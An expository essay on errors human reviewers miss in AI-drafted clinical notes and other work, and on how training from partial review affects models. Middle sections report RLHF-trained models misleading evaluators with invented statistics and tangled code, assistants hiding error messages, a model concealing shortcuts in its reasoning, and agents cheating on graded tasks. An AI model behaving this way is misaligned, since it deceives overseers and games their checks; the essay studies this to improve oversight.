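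Comparing drafts with the final notes at least shows what doctors thought worth changing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 713 edited passages by content, allowing more than one category per passage.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
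|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40% |
| Symptoms | 30% |
| Medication | 27% |
| Diagnosis | 26% |
| Replacing everyday language with medical terms, or the reverse | 7% |
| Abbreviations | 4% |

Clinicians mostly edited clinical content. For example, they corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg and changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Of their 1,804 changes, 556 were insertions and 393 were deletions, whereas the eye doctors who edited answers about cataract surgery deleted far more than they added. A doctor who remembers a visit may find it easier to notice what is missing, although some of the insertions were specialist detail that the scribe couldn't have picked up from the conversation.

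These figures suggest that reviewers don't mainly polish the language. But they aren't correction rates, just as counts of code review comments aren't, and a fluent draft may contain few surface errors to fix. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check whether the final notes were correct. A clinician may also have added a detail because it was missing from the conversation, not because the scribe had made a mistake.

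Doctors also correct claims that are too confident. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians who replaced part of a draft added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Guo and colleagues give the example of changing "due to" to "likely due to". The original wording reads well, so a doctor needs some understanding of the case to object to it.

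Doctors' edits can also remove information. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that doctors mainly deleted, condensed and reframed what the scribe had written. Researchers who compare only the signed note with the transcript would count a detail the doctor deliberately cut as an omission. They also need the draft to tell whether the scribe or the doctor left it out.

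In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians with more complex cases and closer legal or billing scrutiny reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. Some used only the sections they considered reliable. Of the 1,003 British general practitioners surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 141 had used a scribe, and they commonly reported finding errors.

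A doctor's edits don't necessarily improve an AI-drafted note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes for doctors to approve. The doctors felt they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing. The doctors may have missed the important errors, or the drafts may have had few to correct. The doctors also couldn't check the drafts against their own memory of a visit, because the AI had conducted the interviews.

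### What remains in signed notes

The most detailed evidence on signed notes comes from speech recognition, an older technology than AI scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that doctors dictated at two American health organisations in 2016. Software converted the dictation to text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the text at every stage with the original audio.

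| Type of error | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 461 | 328 | 29% |
| Wrong words | 171 | 99 | 42% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Errors in clinical information | 124 | 85 | 31% |
| Clinically significant errors | 41 | 21 | 49% |

(The categories overlap, and the reductions include any new errors the doctors made.)

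Doctors removed about half of the clinically significant errors but only 27% of the others. They corrected errors in clinical information about as often as errors in ordinary English. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6, while all 15 errors in physical examination findings remained.

Doctors were more likely to leave missing words uncorrected than wrong ones, as one would expect if they find it harder to notice what isn't there. But they were even more likely to leave added words uncorrected, so difficulty recalling what was missing can't be the whole explanation. Many of these errors also involved small grammatical words that a doctor could reasonably ignore.

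Other errors were more serious. One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The signed note therefore described a regular dose instead of an optional one, and nothing in the sentence showed that words were missing.

Some doctors missed errors that they could have seen without relying on memory. One signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a groin mass. Transcriptionists marked words they couldn't make out with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. These doctors probably read the notes carelessly, if at all. Doctors signed notes a median of almost a day after getting them back.

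*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same figures appear in the study by Zhou and colleagues as the percentages of notes with such errors. Most of the improvement in that study came from transcriptionists, who reduced the number of affected notes from 138 to 32 before doctors reduced it to 17. A doctor using an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist to catch errors first.

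We can't tell from the study how many of an AI scribe's errors survive a doctor's review. The recordings were of the doctors' dictation, so a symptom that a doctor forgot to dictate didn't count as missing. The doctors were also checking their own words, whereas an AI scribe selects what to include from a conversation and writes its own sentences. Doctors may notice a misheard word more easily than a plausible sentence that nobody said.

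### How researchers could count the errors doctors miss

We don't have a reliable estimate of how many errors from current AI scribes remain after a doctor signs the note, or which types remain most often. Fox and colleagues say they didn't measure what a signing clinician would catch. Their 31.3% figure shouldn't be applied to signed notes, because doctors may correct many of those errors, but we also can't assume that they correct nearly all of them.

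Researchers could find out what doctors miss when they sign AI-drafted notes by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note from each visit. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) used part of this design. Five general practitioners listened to mock consultations, edited computer-generated notes with the audio available, and counted incorrect statements and omissions. The work took each of them about 30 hours. They were judging the drafts, though, so a second group would have had to check the edited notes to find any errors they had missed.

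Planting errors in visit notes would be quicker, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with doctors who had conducted the visits. The physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients had no visit to remember. An experiment with visit notes could vary the delay before review and give some doctors the transcript. If memory is the problem, doctors without the transcript should miss more omissions as the delay grows but spot garbled sentences about as often.

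Linking each sentence of a note to the matching part of the transcript might help doctors check a doubtful dose. But these links can't reveal an omitted symptom, because the note has no sentence about it. To find the omission, someone has to check whether each important fact in the transcript is in the note. None of these studies tested whether either check helps doctors catch more errors.

In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tried the second approach with AI reviewers. They removed facts from notes and had a model list what the transcript established, then look for each fact in the note. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. It did better than the AI reviewers that simply looked for problems, but still missed most of the incomplete notes.

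Errors in a note may spread after a doctor signs it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later clinicians may copy the note, summarise it in a referral or base an order on it. They recommend tracking errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note into the rest of the patient's record. A clinician who reads the note months later usually wasn't at the visit, so is even less likely than the signing doctor to notice that a symptom is missing.

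## Training AI on the judgements of partial reviewers

In the cases so far, the drafting system didn't adapt to its reviewers. A doctor who overlooks a missing symptom signs a worse note, but the AI scribe will draft the next one in much the same way. Developers also train AI systems on people's judgements of their output, and then the errors that reviewers miss can affect future drafts.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. They need the reward model because people couldn't rate all the outputs used in training. But if people tend to prefer a fluent mistranslation to a clumsy accurate translation, the reward model will tend to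 score the mistranslation higher.

Training on partial reviews can leave many errors uncorrected without doing any damage. In the earlier invented example, review left 8 of 80 surface errors and 16 of 20 content errors. If training removed the same shares of errors from future drafts, reviewers who caught errors at the same rates as before would leave about one surface error and 13 content errors. Nearly all the remaining errors would be content errors, but there would be fewer of them than before. Training does harm when a system can earn more reward by neglecting what reviewers don't check, or by making its errors harder to notice.

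### When one quality improves at the expense of another

Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between a quality that reviewers check, such as natural prose in a translation, and one that they don't, such as faithfulness to the original. If it spends a units on the first and b on the second, the true value of the work is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on a quality adds less than the one before. The reviewers reward only √a. The system starts with three units on each quality and four unused.

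| Effort on a and b | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 and 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the system puts its unused effort into a, and the reward and the true value rise together. After (7, 3), more effort on a has to come from b. The first unit moved adds 0.18 to the reward but subtracts 0.32 from the value of b. The last adds 0.16 and subtracts 1. The work ends up worse than at the start, although the reward rose at every step. A developer who tracked only the reward would not know to stop at (7, 3).

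A more capable system can have the same problem. If it spends 20 units of effort, all on a, the true value is 4.47, the same as for 10 units divided equally.

Even weak checking of b helps a lot. If the reviewer gives √b a third of the weight of √a, the system's reward is highest at (9, 1), where the true value is 4.00. With half the weight, the reward is highest at (8, 2), where the true value is 4.24. This matters because most reviewers in the earlier studies caught some content errors, even if they missed many.

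Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a system receives a reward that depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the reward rises with each attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them.
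- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The reward stays the same, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher. This is why b ends at zero in the example.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the system will eventually push true value to or below any given level, however low. First, one of the neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition can hold when each increase in an attribute adds less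 and less value for the resources it uses. In the example with ten units of effort, b can't fall below zero, so true value stops falling at 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. If the system raises the two rewarded attributes equally and the others fall to zero, the total is 14.1. In the paper's calculations, rewarding any two of the four attributes eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

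For AI drafts, the most doubtful assumption is that qualities compete for limited resources. A better language model can improve both the prose and the accuracy of a translation. When GPT-5.0 translated the editorial about the European Union twice, the idiomatic version had fewer errors than the plain one. But qualities do sometimes compete. A translator who can't tell what a sentence means can leave it visibly awkward or write something smooth that may be wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't have the original would probably reward the smooth version.

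Qualities other than accuracy can suffer too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a summarising system trained to maximise ROUGE, a score based on how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable. Any reader could see that fault, but few would notice an inaccuracy in a fluent summary.

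Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the damage in their model. If the system has to leave unrewarded attributes alone, it stops at (7, 3). If a person can change the reward as the system runs, they can start rewarding b once it matters more and gradually bring the system to (5, 5), which is worth 4.47. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than the person can react. The person must also be able to see b, and a reviewer without the original text wouldn't know when faithfulness had started to decline.

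### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often guess about what they can't see, and their guesses affect what a system learns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who can rate an answer without seeing the web pages ChatGPT consulted. The paper adds that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to use such ratings for training.

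In their model, the system produces a sequence of events s with true value G(s). The rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and arrives at an expected value, G_obs(s). Shown two sequences, s and s′, the rater prefers s with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))))

where a higher β means more consistent choices. The larger the apparent difference in value, the more reliably the rater picks the sequence that looks better. With enough comparisons, training therefore maximises the average of G_obs, the apparent value, instead of the average of G.

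Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs graphics software. The rater reads a log, and the assistant can stop error messages from appearing in it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the assistant may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors.

This example uses invented values to show how the rater's suspicion affects the reward. Installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −4. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know there is a problem to fix. The last two columns show the average reward if the rater thinks that 25% or 75% of silent logs come from failed installations.

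| What the assistant does | True value | Reward, 25% suspicion | Reward, 75% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, leaves errors visible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, hides errors | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The trusting rater rewards hiding errors, and the suspicious one rewards leaving them visible. With these values, the switch comes at 50% suspicion.

Suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation shows no message, but the assistant can produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. A rater who doubts that silence means success will reward the long log, while a rater who trusts silence too much will reward an assistant that doesn't install the package at all.

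Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the work looks better than it is, and the second overjustification, where the system wastes effort on making a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The definition of deception they adopt covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive.

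They prove that when training leads to the wrong behaviour, at least one of these failures must occur. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If no behaviour both looks best to the rater and is best, then the one that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the one that is best, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for it. Either the rater overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

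Similar problems could arise if developers trained an AI scribe on ratings from people who hadn't heard the visits. To them, a note that omits a patient's shortness of breath looks the same as one from a visit where the patient never mentioned it. If raters trusted the notes, the scribe would have no reason to include the symptom. Raters who suspected omissions might prefer notes that list every symptom the patient denied, which would give doctors more to read before signing.

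Lang and colleagues tested their two examples with a simulated rater. In the graphics software example, the learned behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tested.

The simulated rater's beliefs never changed, but real raters may grow suspicious after discovering a few hidden failures. If a rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the true value, and both failures would disappear. Few raters know a system that well, especially while training is changing it.

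Accounting for what raters can see and believe improves training, but not always enough. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted method found it in three. The adjusted method can still fail because some ratings fit more than one set of preferences. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not errors were suppressed, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would object to the suppression in that case.

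### Time-limited reviewers and trained models

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes a language model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They had people judge the output of models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

For the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read it all. For the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it and write tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned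 more for correct judgements.

Nobody rated outputs during training. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from people's choices between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

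| | Stories, specialised reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' accuracy before training | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Reviewers' accuracy after training | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues calculated that share only from questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

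The evaluators seem to have been as careful after the AI was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases. For the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

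Training changed the story model's wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

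Wrong programs also became harder to judge. Their code was more tangled, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

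Training left the number of errors about the same but lowered the share that people noticed. That is worse than rewarding fluent prose, which might at least come with better content. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding models based on partial review caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

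### An objection to the experiment

The story experiment had a flaw that makes its results hard to apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

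The model in training didn't see enough of the stories either, because the code cut each one off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

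They then fixed these problems for the general reward model by giving both models the full stories, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas under the original conditions it had fallen slightly while the reward went up.

The missing text explains only part of the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. Llama 3.1 or the added reasoning may therefore have prevented the decline, while the full stories allowed the improvement.

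According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper doesn't mention the missing text. The story experiment is therefore a weak test of standard RLHF, since no careful developer would train a model to answer questions about stories it couldn't read.

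The experiment is more informative as an example of partial review. The reward model reviewed drafts without the full story, like an editor who can't see the original text. But the drafting model also lacked the full story, so the experiment can't show the effect of withholding it from the reward model alone. A better test would give the full story to the drafting model and withhold it only from the reward model. If accuracy still failed to improve, the reward model's partial view would be the likely cause.

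The objection applies less strongly to the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program on real tests. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the training. There were only ten evaluators, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

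Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluations. People in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the flaws in the training don't change that. It's still uncertain how often ordinary training produces such answers. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say it has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. Paid raters with instructions may be harder to mislead than users who click a button after a quick look.

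### When training penalises what the model admits

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can reveal faults that the answer doesn't show. A coding model might write that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, and then produce code that looks normal. If training penalises the model for writing this, it may stop writing it but still leave the bug unfixed.

Google found evidence of this after an accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

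During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the actual number of shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would therefore think that shortcuts had become slightly rarer, and one who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

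Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and in that run mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but weaker evidence about why shortcuts increased, because a model can learn to take more of them whenever an imperfect grader rewards the result. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

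### Human reviewers and automatic graders

None of these studies trained a model directly on new ratings from people who could see only part of its work. Only Wen and colleagues collected new judgements from human reviewers, and their reviewers judged finished outputs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems, and Lang and colleagues simulated their rater. Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences, then checked the answers against an answer key. The penalty in Google's training run was automatic.

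An automatic grader's checks can be as incomplete as a person's, but the grader won't become suspicious after a bad experience. It also applies the same incomplete check to every output, which makes its gaps easier to exploit during training. However, developers can run a full set of tests on every program, while a person has time for only a few.

Rewarding shortcuts may also affect behaviour outside the graded task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom). If this happens, checking the qualities of the code that weren't rewarded wouldn't reveal all the damage.

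The newest models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested whether 20 models, working as agents, would get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 62.8% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

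Such low rates are evidence that training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, but they don't show how often people would accept the wrong answers these models still give. A test for shortcuts can also miss some. If developers trained a model on the test's results, the model's score could fall either because it cheated less or because the test detected less of its cheating.

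## Oversight designs tested against these errors

If reviewers missed fewer errors, developers could also train AI systems on better judgements. Researchers have tested several designs that might help, mostly on code, factual questions and mathematics. The results usually provide evidence about translations and clinical notes only by analogy.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a draft has 100 surface errors and 100 content errors. Two reviewers without the reference each catch 80% of the surface errors and 10% of the content errors. A reviewer with the reference catches 50% of the surface errors and 70% of the content errors. The table shows how many errors escape the original pair, and how many escape if the reviewer with the reference replaces one of them, assuming reviewers miss errors independently.

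| Reviewers | Surface errors that escape | Content errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Two without the reference | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 |
| One without it and one with it | 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 | 100 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 |

The change more than doubles the surface errors but cuts total errors from 85 to 37. Someone who judged the two results by how well they read would prefer the one with 85 errors.

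Two reviewers who both lack the reference are unlikely to miss errors independently. Suppose a draft has 100 content errors, 80 of them invisible without the reference, and each reviewer independently catches half of the other 20. Each reviewer then catches 10% of the errors, but two together leave 85, and adding more reviewers can't reduce that below 80. If each reviewer instead had an independent 10% chance of catching any of the 100 errors, twenty reviewers would leave about 12.

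Reviewers can share blind spots about visible errors too. If both catch the same 80 surface errors, 20 escape instead of 4. In general, if two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses and is zero if they are independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this correlation for wrong answers to questions about factual accuracy, unsafe plans, deception and similar matters. It was 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between a model and a small committee of people. With those values, two reviewers who each miss 20% of the surface errors would leave 14 or 11 of them instead of 4. A person and an AI system therefore make a better pair than two AI systems of equal accuracy, though not nearly as good a pair as the independence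 assumption suggests.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that points out possible faults in a draft for a person to consider. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
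2. They rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to score highly.

Inserting bugs addresses a weakness of training on partial reviews, where raters who don't know what is wrong with the code might reward a critique for sounding thorough.

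CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code for a median of about 50 minutes. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. A critic model can help with both problems, but it can't check a draft against material it doesn't have.

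Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They removed some of its comments about bugs that didn't exist. They deleted comments more often than they added new ones, so they mostly filtered out false alarms. They probably didn't catch most of the bugs CriticGPT missed. The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues likewise found no more of the planted issues.

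OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only flagged answers, so it doesn't show that critiques quadrupled the number of errors found. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, the lowered ratings would also amount to 6% of the total. Some raters may also have believed problems that CriticGPT invented.

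(An often-quoted figure of 63% needs similar care. The paper's abstract gives it as the share of cases in which raters preferred the models' critiques of natural errors to human ones. OpenAI's announcement gives it as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.)

OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole program and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the changed lines. This is direct evidence that wider access helps a reviewer, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that many bugs aren't visible in the changed lines.

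OpenAI deliberately lets this reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It aims for comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A doubtful comment about a serious bug may fail this test, so a review without comments doesn't mean the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

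The same underlying model, Codex, writes and reviews code. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex-written code and 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take the reviewer's similar effectiveness on both as a sign that shared blind spots aren't seriously weakening oversight. But these rates cover only problems the reviewer commented on, so they exclude any it missed because of a blind spot it shares with the writer. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code.

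### What several critics still miss

AI reviewers from different developers can catch some of the errors that others miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting other important ones. Between March and June 2026, Litvak tested whether general AI models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

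The remaining seven errors were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and participant exclusion. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran several analyses and published only the one that worked. None of the systems flagged its absence.

All 11 systems in Litvak's results missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, their individual scores imply that together they would almost certainly have found all 100. This overlap is the best direct evidence here that shared blind spots can consist of omissions, though it comes from AI reviewers rather than people. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the top scorer made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a person would still have to decide which to act on. Litvak also relied on an AI judge, with some spot checks, to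 decide which comments matched a planted error.

### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The debaters are meant to narrow a difficult question to a disagreement that the judge can resolve. If one claimed that a translation was complete, the other could quote a clause that was left out. Debate should therefore expose content errors that one side can demonstrate. It would probably miss errors that neither side raises and leave open disputes that the judge can't settle.

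*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

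| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after questioning a single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people with a weighted vote, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, whereas a single advocate didn't help. But individual judges still chose wrongly 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

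Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that are closer to the problem of a missing reference. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than a single advocate. Judges who had the same information as the debaters didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Debate may therefore be most useful to someone like an editor who can't see the original, although the judges in these experiments answered questions about stories and didn't search a draft for errors.

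One objection to debate is that a debater can mislead without stating anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a judge interprets it. The opposing debater has a reason to expose a misleading frame, but this helps only if the judge gives the reply enough weight. *Confirmation bias* raises another objection, that people may defer to a system they believe knows more than they do. But a judge can't defer to both debaters at once, and the results for people who began with false beliefs suggest that debate can overcome some bias.

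Debate could also become less reliable as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system became stronger.

### Splitting a task into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a long answer may be able to check its parts. This will probably expose errors within a part, but miss errors in how the parts fit together and anything left out of the list of parts.

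In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took only the questions where GPT-5-mini had been unsure of its overall answer, and had it divide them into subtasks and answer each one. People had to answer the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 0.8 and could also correct the others. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

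People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that needed a web search, but it didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model broke down the subject matter of a conversation, which didn't help people decide whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The tests used fewer than 200 questions in total, so the individual gains are rough estimates.

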